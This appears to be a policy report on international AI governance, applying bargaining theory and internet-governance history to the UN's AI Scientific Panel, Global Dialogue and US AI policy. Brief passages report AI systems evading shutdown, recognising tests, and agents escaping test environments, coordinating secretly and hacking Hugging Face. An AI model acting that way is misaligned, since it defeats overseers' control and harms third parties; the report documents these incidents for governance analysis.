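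In his model, two states choose between two deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one, and each holds out until somebody gives in. The first state values its preferred deal at x and the other at y. While they wait, the states bear yearly costs of c1 and c2 for having no agreement. The discount rate, r, measures how much less they care about a benefit that comes a year later. If nobody gives in at once, the average wait in years is:

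(x − y) / (r × [1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 1 (x), the worse deal is worth 0 (y), each side's cost of having no agreement is 5, and the discount rate (r) is 10 per cent. Compared with no agreement, the better deal is then only a fifth better than the worse one, and the average wait for a deal is a year. If both costs fall to 0.5, the better deal is three times as good as the worse one and the average wait rises to ten years. If the discount rate also falls to 5 per cent, the wait rises to twenty years.

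The talks on enhanced cooperation resembled the slow version, since governments could easily do without an agreement on a subject they expected to matter for decades. But the formula cannot forecast how long any real dispute will last. The model offers states only two deals, and Fearon noted that one side may give in early. He also listed other reasons for slow talks, such as technical complexity and domestic politics.

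The state that loses less by waiting has the stronger position, which fits Stephen Krasner's findings in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He compared several kinds of international communication and found that states established no common rules where they disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal, as in radio broadcasting and observing the earth from satellites. In those cases, he wrote, "stronger states have simply done what they pleased".

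States established rules where power was more even and they needed to coordinate. They had little trouble dividing up radio frequencies before the 1970s, when the main aim was to avoid an outcome nobody wanted. Conflict grew when new technology shifted power and states began to care more about which arrangement they got. Krasner's conclusion fits the root zone, where governments disputed principles, held unequal power and agreed on no new regime. He published it more than a decade before the Tunis summit, so he can't have adjusted it to fit the result.

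### Five predictions

These theories, together with the internet's history, suggest five predictions about AI safety bodies.

1. Bodies that work by consensus and include the dominant states will produce forums, reports and non-binding declarations. Institutions with power over those states will fail as the council in the table did. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, describe a similar trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators watered down the 2015 Paris climate agreement, for example, so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate. The prediction would be wrong if the United States and China agreed by consensus to let an international body inspect or restrict their AI developers, although the no-deal outcome had not worsened for either of them. A treaty among a few like-minded states would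 not refute it, and neither would one that left each government in charge at home, as the cybercrime conventions do.

2. Governments will fight again over the terms they leave undefined. A vague term lets everyone accept a text, but the disagreement returns when somebody has to apply it. In a statement published by CircleID, Kleinwächter told the UN that there was no agreed definition of "AI governance" and proposed writing one, as his working group had done for internet governance. That would help less than he suggests. Governments adopted the group's definition and reaffirmed it in 2025, but they went on arguing about the "respective roles" it left open. An early test will come in autumn 2027, when the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both of the UN's AI bodies. If governments put a vague term about authority into practice without reopening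 the argument, or fight just as often over terms they have defined clearly, the prediction fails.

3. A dominant state will yield control only when keeping it grows costly and the successor is acceptable. The United States gave up its role in the root zone after both conditions had been met, as it saw them. A state that gave up a valuable form of control without either condition would refute the prediction, as would one that held on for many years despite both. Observers need to judge the cost before the state gives way, because afterwards it is too easy to conclude that the cost must have been high.

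4. Fights over legitimacy will move to membership. If governments agree that a body will only advise or discuss, they have little authority left to argue about, but they can still argue about seats, speaking time and control of the agenda. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI bodies may involve companies and campaigners, but that states still have the final say in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out commitments. Groups outside government therefore have reason to keep pressing for a larger part. Evidence against the prediction would be a series of advisory bodies whose members nobody disputed, while governments fought over what the bodies were allowed to do.

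5. Technical coordination will work where compliance pays everyone. Governments and companies should be able to agree on shared vocabulary or test formats that save them all work, much as states agreed on radio frequencies. Fearon gives air traffic guidelines as an example of rules that largely enforce themselves. Repeated failure to agree on something that benefited everybody would count against the prediction. So would success in the opposite case, if competing developers all kept to an expensive safety standard that nobody enforced and that each could profit by ignoring.

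### No single list

Whether the predictions apply to AI depends on how similar the two subjects are, which people who had worked on internet governance debated on the website CircleID in early 2026. Chris McElroy, a businessman who had taken part in several internet governance working groups, began the exchange with *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, a list of questions. He asked whether the AI summits were recreating WSIS and, if so, how to avoid "the 20-year deadlock that followed", and whether AI's lack of a root would make it easier or harder to govern.

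Mark Datysgeld, who replied under the article, thought the lack of a root changed everything, because nobody needs to use the same AI model as everyone else. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), people can copy them, retrain the model and run it where they like. He argued that useful open models already ran on consumer graphics cards and that governments could not recall the copies. He doubted that another chokepoint, such as the supply of computing power, could become too restrictive to get around.

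McElroy answered with an example from his time as a small contractor in Philadelphia. The city had to let anyone bid for federally funded repairs to old houses, but it made the winners wait a year for payment, so only large firms could afford to take part. Governments and large companies could shut out small AI developers in the same way without banning anyone. Datysgeld conceded that governments could shape who operates at scale, but said this would not remove what people could already do with open models.

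They were partly answering different questions. Datysgeld is right that no government can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. But he compared one of the best open models of early 2026 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A safety body worried about the most capable systems needs to influence the few companies that can build them, which are much easier to find than people running older models at home.

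Because AI has no root like the internet's, companies also have one less reason to cooperate. A company can ignore shared AI standards and still have a working product. The fifth prediction therefore covers a smaller part of AI than it did of the internet. The third prediction is harder to test because AI has no single contract that could lapse, as the US government's contract with ICANN did.

Charles Mok, a trustee of the Internet Society and a research scholar at Stanford, also writes in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that companies can charge for domain names because each one has to be unique, and that part of the money supports ICANN and pays for wide participation in its work. No AI body has a similar income.

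### Developers can gain by cheating

A developer that promises to run costly safety tests and then skips them may release its model before its rivals. Governing the internet's naming system never involved this kind of temptation, so AI raises the enforcement problem in Fearon's account as well as the bargaining problem.

In his model, each state gains an amount a per year by cheating while the other still cooperates. The other state notices after a delay of D years and stops cooperating for good, after which both bear the yearly cost c. With a deal worth z per year to each of them, cheating does not pay as long as:

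r × D ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that z is 0.5, c is 1 and r is 10 per cent. If cheating brings in 2 a year, the deal survives a detection delay of up to about seven years. If it brings in 10, the delay can't exceed about a year and a half. The more a party can gain by secretly breaking an AI agreement, the faster the other parties must be able to detect it.

If governments do not expect to detect cheating in time, they have no reason to bargain seriously. Fearon expected them instead to discuss how monitoring might work, to sign vague agreements, or not to negotiate at all. This makes the first prediction harder to interpret, because a weak AI declaration could result either from a dispute over who should decide or from doubts about verification. If monitoring improved and governments still avoided binding commitments that they could reliably check, the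 dispute over authority would be the better explanation.

### Greater risks

In the statement published by CircleID, Kleinwächter supported his case for stronger AI rules with a comparison from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible. Governments require cars to have brakes and steering wheels, and Hinton thinks AI needs similar rules.

Greater danger could make agreement easier. If each of the three parties in the table lost 3 by going without a deal, they would all prefer the council to no deal. Scharpf also observed that governments aware of a common vulnerability sometimes stop haggling and work on the problem together, as several small European countries did. In Fearon's formula, too, greater losses from having no agreement shorten the wait for one.

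However, this depends on what governments believe. A government may accept that AI is dangerous but think that letting a rival get ahead is more dangerous, in which case the council looks worse to it as well. Scharpf also noted that joint decisions suffer when a policy's costs are definite but its benefits are uncertain. AI safety rules often fit this pattern, because a developer can calculate what a delay costs, but nobody can easily show which accident it prevented.

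### Companies hold the knowledge

The engineers who built the internet's institutions worked largely in the open, many of them at universities. McElroy described AI as mostly corporate and proprietary. Datysgeld called that an American view based on a few famous companies, and pointed to open research, much of it Chinese. The question that matters most for safety bodies is the narrower one he acknowledged, about who controls the training and evaluation of the most advanced models.

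Cihon and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to build central institutions for new technologies. Progress tends to be hard when a few states have far more at stake than the others, or when companies know much more than governments do. They thought AI met both conditions. Slow talks could also let the leaders establish practices that others then have to accept.

Alejandro Pisanty, of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, thought that companies would take part only under pressure. He was replying to *FW* (Crépin-Leblond, 2026), which forwarded Mok's article to a mailing list about the internet's core values, and he cited the history of tobacco and environmental regulation. In his account, powerful companies first deny the problem, then play it down, then deny responsibility. They accept mild rules once they fear harsher ones, and then try to weaken or capture the regulator. He added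 that someone needs a reason to pay for the new institutions.

The Tunis dispute was mostly about which governments should have a say. With AI, governments could settle that question and still depend on companies for the facts they need to act. It therefore matters how companies, as well as states, would fare without a deal, and a leading developer can carry on if there are no rules.

### Many countries want their own AI

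Mok argued mainly from what people want. The internet's founders hoped for "one world, one Internet", but he doubted that any sane person wanted "one world, one AI". People associate internet sovereignty with shutdowns and fragmentation, but many governments regard sovereign AI as a way to protect their autonomy, languages and cultures, and they want more suppliers to choose from. When McElroy asked how to prevent AI governance from becoming a new digital colonialism, Mok told him not to worry, because "In AI, we have China."

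If other countries can get what they need from several suppliers, or build it themselves, they gain less from a council that restrains the dominant state. Suppose the council in the table were worth only 1 each to the rival and the bloc, and still -2 to the dominant state. The rival and the bloc would have to give up all their gains to win its consent, so they would have no reason to pursue a council. Demand for a council may therefore be weaker for AI than it was for the internet. That would also produce a forum, but for a different reason. Countries that can't afford their own AI would still have a grievance.

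Approaches to AI also vary more than approaches to internet governance ever did, according to Pisanty. Internet engineers had tested and combined their ideas by about 2000, before many governments were paying attention, whereas governments are already competing over AI.

### What the internet can still teach

Mok thought the internet's experience was still useful despite the differences. He thought AI governance lacked two things that internet governance had offered: bottom-up decisions and power shared with people outside governments and large companies. He dismissed the AI summits as investment "roadshows" and said comparing them with WSIS was like comparing "an apple with a horse". That is a fair complaint about the summits, but it does not apply to the UN's panel and dialogue.

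Sophia Bekele, whose company had sought to run the .africa domain, replied that ICANN was a warning. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, she listed applicants who had won independent reviews against ICANN and gained little. One panel ordered ICANN to pay $235,000 to an applicant, which still did not get .inc, .llc or .llp. Her own company had won its review, but she argued that the procedures had still let ICANN avoid a trial of the evidence. She has a stake, but her examples show that a body can have a complaints process and still leave a successful complainant without a remedy.

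Bekele also accused Mok of offering ICANN as a model for AI. Mok replied in the comments that he had meant the opposite, and she quoted a 2024 post in which he had called ICANN a "potential model". By the end of the exchange, neither was recommending that AI governance copy ICANN.

Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, made the most direct case for learning from the internet. He drew three lessons: include all stakeholders, bring in developing countries from the start, and give civil society a voice. This is good advice for opening up a body, but it does not explain how the body would get governments to agree. The Internet Governance Forum has done all three fairly well for twenty years and still makes no decisions.

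### How little one case can prove

The internet dispute is a single case in which several possible causes of deadlock were present together, so it cannot fully separate their effects. A few comparisons still help. The second working group on enhanced cooperation failed even after the United States had given up its oversight, so American control was not the only obstacle, although attitudes formed under that control may have persisted. The UN cybercrime treaty suggests that the subject and the voting rule also mattered.

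The choice of cases can mislead too. Fearon warned that scholars tend to study the talks that governments thought worth holding, so they may underestimate problems, such as cheating, that kept other talks from starting. Scharpf adds evidence from German and European politics, and Krasner from older communications technologies, but their cases also have distinctive features.

The internet's history also can't confirm the five predictions, because they are partly based on it. AI provides new evidence, and its international bodies differ in ways that help test the predictions. The UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel despite a US vote against it, while the summits depend on governments choosing to sign a declaration and the Frontier Model Forum admits no governments. If all of these bodies stalled in the same way, consensus rules could not be the main reason. But there are few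 of them, and many of the same governments and companies take part in several, so even a clear pattern would be weaker evidence than the number of bodies suggests.

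## Is the United Nations repeating the pattern with its AI panel and dialogue?

Of all the AI bodies, the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue most resemble what governments created at Tunis. They are therefore a good test of the first two predictions: that governments will set up forums and reports instead of institutions with power over the leading states, and that they will fight again over whatever they left undefined. So far the first prediction has held. The main test of the second comes in September 2027, but some likely disputes are already visible.

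### From a recommendation to a resolution

In September 2024 the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General, proposed a scientific panel like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the experts wanted the dialogue to work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI.

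Later that month, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation in which they promised to create both bodies. They left the details to diplomats. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, which lasted until August 2025.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, kept both bodies but dropped the framework. The Global Dialogue became a platform to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), noted only that the Compact's commitments concerned "the non-military domain", but by mid-July negotiators had limited the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to that domain. The final text kept this limit.

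The General Assembly adopted the AI resolution on 26 August without a vote. The United States did not ask for one, although that same morning it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A month later, the United States denounced "global governance" of AI in the Security Council and stayed away from the Dialogue's launch, although Microsoft and Meta both took part.

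The table compares the Internet Governance Forum, as governments described it in paragraphs 72 and 77 of the Tunis Agenda and as it worked in practice, with the AI panel and dialogue they created twenty years later.

| | Internet Governance Forum | Global Dialogue | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Discussion, with no oversight of existing institutions | Discussion and exchange of experience | Assessment of existing research |
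| Output | Recommendations "where appropriate"; in practice, summaries | A summary by the co-chairs; in 2027, "common understandings" among governments | One "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus short briefs |
| Decision rule | None | None for the summary; unstated for the common understandings | None in the resolution; members settled on "broad consensus" |
| Secretariat | A small UN staff | UN staff, within existing resources | UN staff, within existing resources |
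| Funding | Almost entirely donations | Existing UN funds and donations | Existing UN funds and donations |
| Review | Within five years | 2027 | 2027 |
| Excluded subjects | Daily technical operations | Military AI | Military AI |

The Dialogue is formally weaker than the Internet Governance Forum. It lasts at most two days, while the forum usually lasts a week, and governments gave the Dialogue no right to make recommendations. But they gave it a route to a decision, which the forum never had. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must hold consultations among governments and bring the result to a high-level review of the Compact. The discussion is multistakeholder, since companies and campaigners can contribute their views, but only governments take part in the agreement.

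### Choosing forty scientists

Like the Panel, the Working Group on Internet Governance had 40 members, but the Working Group's job was to propose who should govern the internet. The Panel's members assess evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and can record their disagreements in the assessment.

Governments argued over who should choose the Panel's members. CSIS found that many developing countries stressed sovereignty and wanted states to shape the Panel, while many Western governments wanted independent experts picked on merit. CSIS also worried about how undemocratic governments might use their influence. Under the resolution's compromise, the Secretary-General ran an open call and recommended a list to the General Assembly, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The list had to balance regions and sexes, with no more than two people sharing a nationality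 or employer, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General chose 40, and the Assembly considered them as a single list on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote. It also cited sovereignty, but as a reason to have no panel at all, and called both the panel and the dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

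Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, alleging that the expert had close links to Russian state institutions. The vote covered the whole list, so Ukraine could register its objection only by abstaining. Britain asked the Panel's members to publish rules for how they would write reports and handle disagreements. China wanted them to treat capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI, as a "core issue".

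Only one of the two main objections fits the fourth prediction, that disputes about legitimacy would move to membership once a body could only advise. Ukraine's complaint was about membership. The American objection was about whether the UN should have such a body at all, which is a dispute about authority that the advisory mandate did not prevent.

The vote also shows that a majority can go ahead without the United States, the world's leading AI power, whereas a single determined government could block any agreement in the working groups on enhanced cooperation. The majority could do so because the Panel imposes no obligations on anyone. Two American scientists still sit on the Panel, along with two from China and one each from Russia and Iran. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

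### What the scientists reported

The Panel first met in March 2026 and had to present its work in July. After one meeting in person and more than 60 online, it published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report's main argument is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act on AI now, they do so without enough evidence, but if they wait for the evidence, it may be too late.

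The members found that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. Models now score almost perfectly on many standard tests, and some may recognise when researchers are testing them. No one yet has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and in laboratories some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members thought the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

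They also described how few people make the decisions. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models. The safety data that governments' own experts see is mostly what developers choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models.

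The Panel declined to draw a conclusion on several subjects. For example, employment had fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but Danish data showed almost no effect. The Panel could not say whether gains on individual tasks would add up to faster growth, or how much AI had raised the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found little evidence about whether any of them work.

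The members took the ban on military subjects literally, leaving out autonomous weapons and any risks from chemical and biological technologies that touch on the military domain. This is a serious omission for anybody interested in catastrophic risk, though it follows from the resolution. It also bears on the second prediction, because governments wrote this limit in plain words and nobody on the Panel has had to argue about what it means. The subject went instead to the Security Council, where France used its presidency in September 2026 to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety of the most advanced AI, including loss of human control.

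The Panel has two weaknesses that it cannot fix itself. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it cannot require a company to hand over test results. It also depends on donations. The secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, "without whom" the Panel could not have done its work. The Internet Governance Forum has run on donations for twenty years, so the Panel might too, but a few donors could leave it without enough money to operate, without any vote in the Assembly.

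The Panel's speed is more encouraging. As the General Assembly opened in September, the Panel published a brief on AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little supervision. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the brief described an incident from that July. Agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Governments thus had a scientific account of the incident about two months after it happened.

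### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the ITU's annual AI for Good summit. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, from the civil society project CADE, reports the co-chairs' figures of more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a count of 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. By either count, the Dialogue drew more governments than most AI summits have invited.

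In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against two days of "scripted national statements". *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars for the law journal blog EJIL: Talk!, later examined the national statements for a shared understanding of the problem and found that human rights did not provide one. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly mentioned human rights, but Japan and Türkiye did not. The joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not contain the words "human rights", "dignity" or "freedom". Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, so the omission probably reflects what the whole group could accept rather than what each member believes.

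The scholars also found no agreement on basic principles of governance. Many delegations called for coordination but said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The only theme that recurred everywhere was access to the technology and the ability to set conditions on it. The scholars thought this could produce actual commitments. They may be right, but the common ground in Geneva was mostly about sharing AI and much less about making it safe.

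The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" that they observed:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs sustained investment.
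- Everybody must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet.

The co-chairs were careful to say that they *observed* convergence rather than report an agreement, and the resolution does not require governments to approve their summary. They also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of the possible disagreements. China's state news agency was less careful. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the Dialogue itself "has called for" such a system, but nobody in Geneva had the power to make that call on behalf of the rest.

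Their point on human rights is the most doubtful of the four, because so many statements left the subject out. A government can accept that everybody must "consider" human rights without accepting any particular duty. Such wording prevented open disagreement in Geneva, much as "respective roles" did at Tunis, and the argument could easily start again over it.

Participants from outside government had a different complaint. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, academics and human rights groups, reported that participants at a Geneva workshop agreed there were now plenty of places to exchange views, but they had no way to see how their contributions affected the outcome.

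### The case for including everybody

The Dialogue's main merit for developing countries is that it includes them. The G7 and the OECD consist mostly of rich states, and the Panel's report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Those countries will still be affected by AI systems designed elsewhere. The Group of 77 has asked for international frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries". Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as the first co-chairs an attempt to shift influence away from the usual Western states.

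Including every country leads to a weaker text. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the central tension in the process is that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes it harder for members to get past the lowest common denominator. A seat also lets a country speak but doesn't provide it with computers. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) asked for financing and measurable progress.

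Reforming governments' demands have changed since 2005, when many wanted a share in overseeing the root zone. In Geneva they mostly asked for money, skills and computing power. These are easier to trade than sovereignty, because a rich country can provide some of them and keep the rest. Wealthier states could therefore pay for capacity in return for poorer ones supporting common safety rules, a bargain that was not available at WSIS. But the precedents are poor, since WSIS's own fund for connecting poor countries did not last.

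### China's two tracks

China has consistently sided with developing countries. At the Security Council in September 2025, it argued that every nation needed a seat, or AI governance would become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, also attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers", clearly meaning American limits on advanced chip exports. The global AI governance plan China published in July 2025 makes the UN the main forum.

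In the same month, China proposed its Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), outside the UN. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, describes WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica as the two camps with which a UN process cannot compete. Supporters can fairly answer that a body for practical cooperation need not compete with a forum for debate. But WAICO gives China an alternative if the UN disappoints it. In Fearon's model, negotiators who lose little by waiting hold out longer. Both leading AI powers now have their own group to fall back on, much as the two sides did over cybercrime.

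China's support for the UN has so far required no concessions from it. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a Chinese developer or delay a Chinese model, and China has not had to decide whether it would accept a UN body that could. This is a better reason to be cautious about its support than the one CSIS gives, which is that China is using the UN to weaken American leadership and win friends while Washington withdraws. CSIS is an American think tank assessing a rival, and China's position has been steady since before Washington withdrew.

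### A second talking shop, or something new?

CSIS was sceptical in 2025, calling the resolution a "minimum common denominator". It thought the Dialogue mattered more as a symbol than for any effect on regulation, because little can happen without the country that leads in the technology. The US position has hardly changed since. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite view. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches to the General Assembly that month, compared with five speeches four years earlier, so lack of interest is not the problem.

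The favourable verdict on the Panel and Dialogue rests on their design. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) admired their ambition. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the Panel as a "scientific backbone" for the political talks, since it must present its findings at every Dialogue. By contrast, the WSIS working group had the same 40 people handle both evidence and politics, and the Internet Governance Forum has no scientific body reporting to it. The Panel's members also have full control over what they publish, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. This makes the Panel quicker and more independent, but governments can more easily ignore findings they never had to accept.

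Better evidence probably would not have helped much at WSIS, because governments were arguing about who should decide, and even the UN's map of internet issues could not settle that. With AI, the argument is partly factual. Governments differ over how dangerous advanced systems are and whether anyone could detect a developer that broke a promise. If the Panel narrowed those differences, it could change what governments expect to lose without an agreement, which in the bargaining theories largely determines whether they make a deal. That is an advantage over WSIS, but it depends on the governments that matter believing the Panel, and one of them voted against creating it.

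Chatham House sees a more modest role for the Dialogue as a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that connects the smaller groups where states and companies already cooperate. Costa Rica suggested in Geneva that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable categories of risk and common ways to report incidents. The think tank concedes that this could not bind the United States or China, and that a clumsy attempt might add to fragmentation. Even so, such a programme would give the Dialogue something to produce besides summaries.

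### New York, and the review of 2027

The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Panel's first full report is due in 2027 and will inform the discussion. The co-chairs' hardest task, which governments set in paragraph 8 of the resolution, is to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The result goes to the high-level review of the Compact in September.

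Nobody has defined "common understanding", which in this respect resembles "enhanced cooperation". The resolution leaves open whether a common understanding is a list of topics or a set of principles, and whether one government can block it. The procedure is much clearer, however, because the common understandings have two named co-chairs, a deadline and a meeting at which they are due. If the co-chairs deliver a text that governments then apply without disputing its meaning, the second prediction will have failed its first test. A list of uncontroversial topics would prove little either way.

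Governments may also use the review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Opponents cannot end them by withholding consent, as they could at WSIS, because the Assembly can decide by majority, as it did with the 40 names. Chatham House notes that a new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue alone but could give it less priority. The resolution requires UN staff to support both bodies within existing resources, which are shrinking.

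## Does US dominance in AI play the part that US control of the root zone played?

The United States voted against the UN's Scientific Panel and lost, but the defeat did it little harm because the Panel has no power over American companies. The third prediction is that a dominant state gives up control only when keeping it becomes burdensome and an acceptable successor exists. Applying this to AI first requires identifying what the United States controls.

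### Several kinds of control

In 2005 the US government's one important power over the internet was the right to approve each change to a single list, the root zone. American strength in AI is much more spread out. Private companies own the models, other companies design the chips, and several government departments have some influence over both.

The US government has claimed little formal authority over what the companies release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give officials up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before its release. The order rules out compulsory licensing, so the United States has no licensing power to hand to an international body.

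The US government does intervene in other ways. A presidential memorandum signed three days after the order directs officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. In July Kerry criticised an "embargo on Anthropic's latest models", which he thought would ruin the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

The US government's strongest control is over chips, because it decides which ones China may buy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the current limit, Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip. In mid-November the Commerce Department also restricted access to chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

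China contests all of this. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying so, but the Scientific Panel's figures on computing power also show a wide American lead. The lead is narrower for models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, he tried to defend it with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked him. His team fought off the attack with an open model from China, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

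| | Root zone in 2005 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the US government controls | Approval of each change to one list | Chip exports; early access to models if companies agree |
| Who does the work | ICANN and Verisign, under government contracts | Companies that own their models and chips |
| Rivals | None that most users could see | China, with its own chips and open models |
| Value to the United States | Some influence, little money | A commercial and military lead |
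| How control could end | The government lets a contract lapse | The government accepts outside limits, or rivals catch up |

The US government could give up the root zone in one step, by ending a clerical check, but it has no single thing to give up in AI. Yielding control would mean admitting foreign inspectors to American laboratories, promising to hold back certain models, or letting somebody else decide on chip exports. Each of these would be a much larger concession.

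The United States lets China buy H200s that it could withhold, though no international body has asked it to. This is trade policy and leaves control with the United States, which has kept the right to refuse the next order and tightened the rules on rented chips a few days before Bessent spoke. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not reaching China.

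### From Bletchley to the "globalist scheme"

For several years the United States supported most of the AI agreements other governments proposed. CSIS notes that the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts, a year later. Under President Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In 2024 it led a General Assembly resolution on AI and backed the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

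The second Trump administration refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, although it was not binding. Some months later it dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute. CSIS notes that American officials in Paris had not yet rejected global governance outright. That September, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He repeated this position at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

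The administration has given several reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that international efforts often promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. Kratsios told the Security Council that worry about existential risk was an "ideological fixation". He wanted American AI to become the world's benchmark through adoption by other countries, and offered to help partners build their own systems on American infrastructure.

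President Trump took the same position at the General Assembly in September 2026. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared people who fear it to those who warn about climate change (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He promised not to stifle AI, which he said would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", and said the Justice Department would keep watch (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*).

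These statements mark less of a change than they seem to. The Biden administration endorsed common texts, but none of them gave an outside body power over an American developer. The second Trump administration withdrew only US agreement in principle.

The administration has also kept negotiating with other governments. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that Washington would press the other members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. G20 ministers met in North Carolina the next day and approved a statement warning against overly strict rules for new technologies, according to RYT9's Thai report, *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI*. In June the United States and 34 other countries had signed a joint statement supporting AI-led growth. The administration evidently accepts international declarations that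 argue against regulation.

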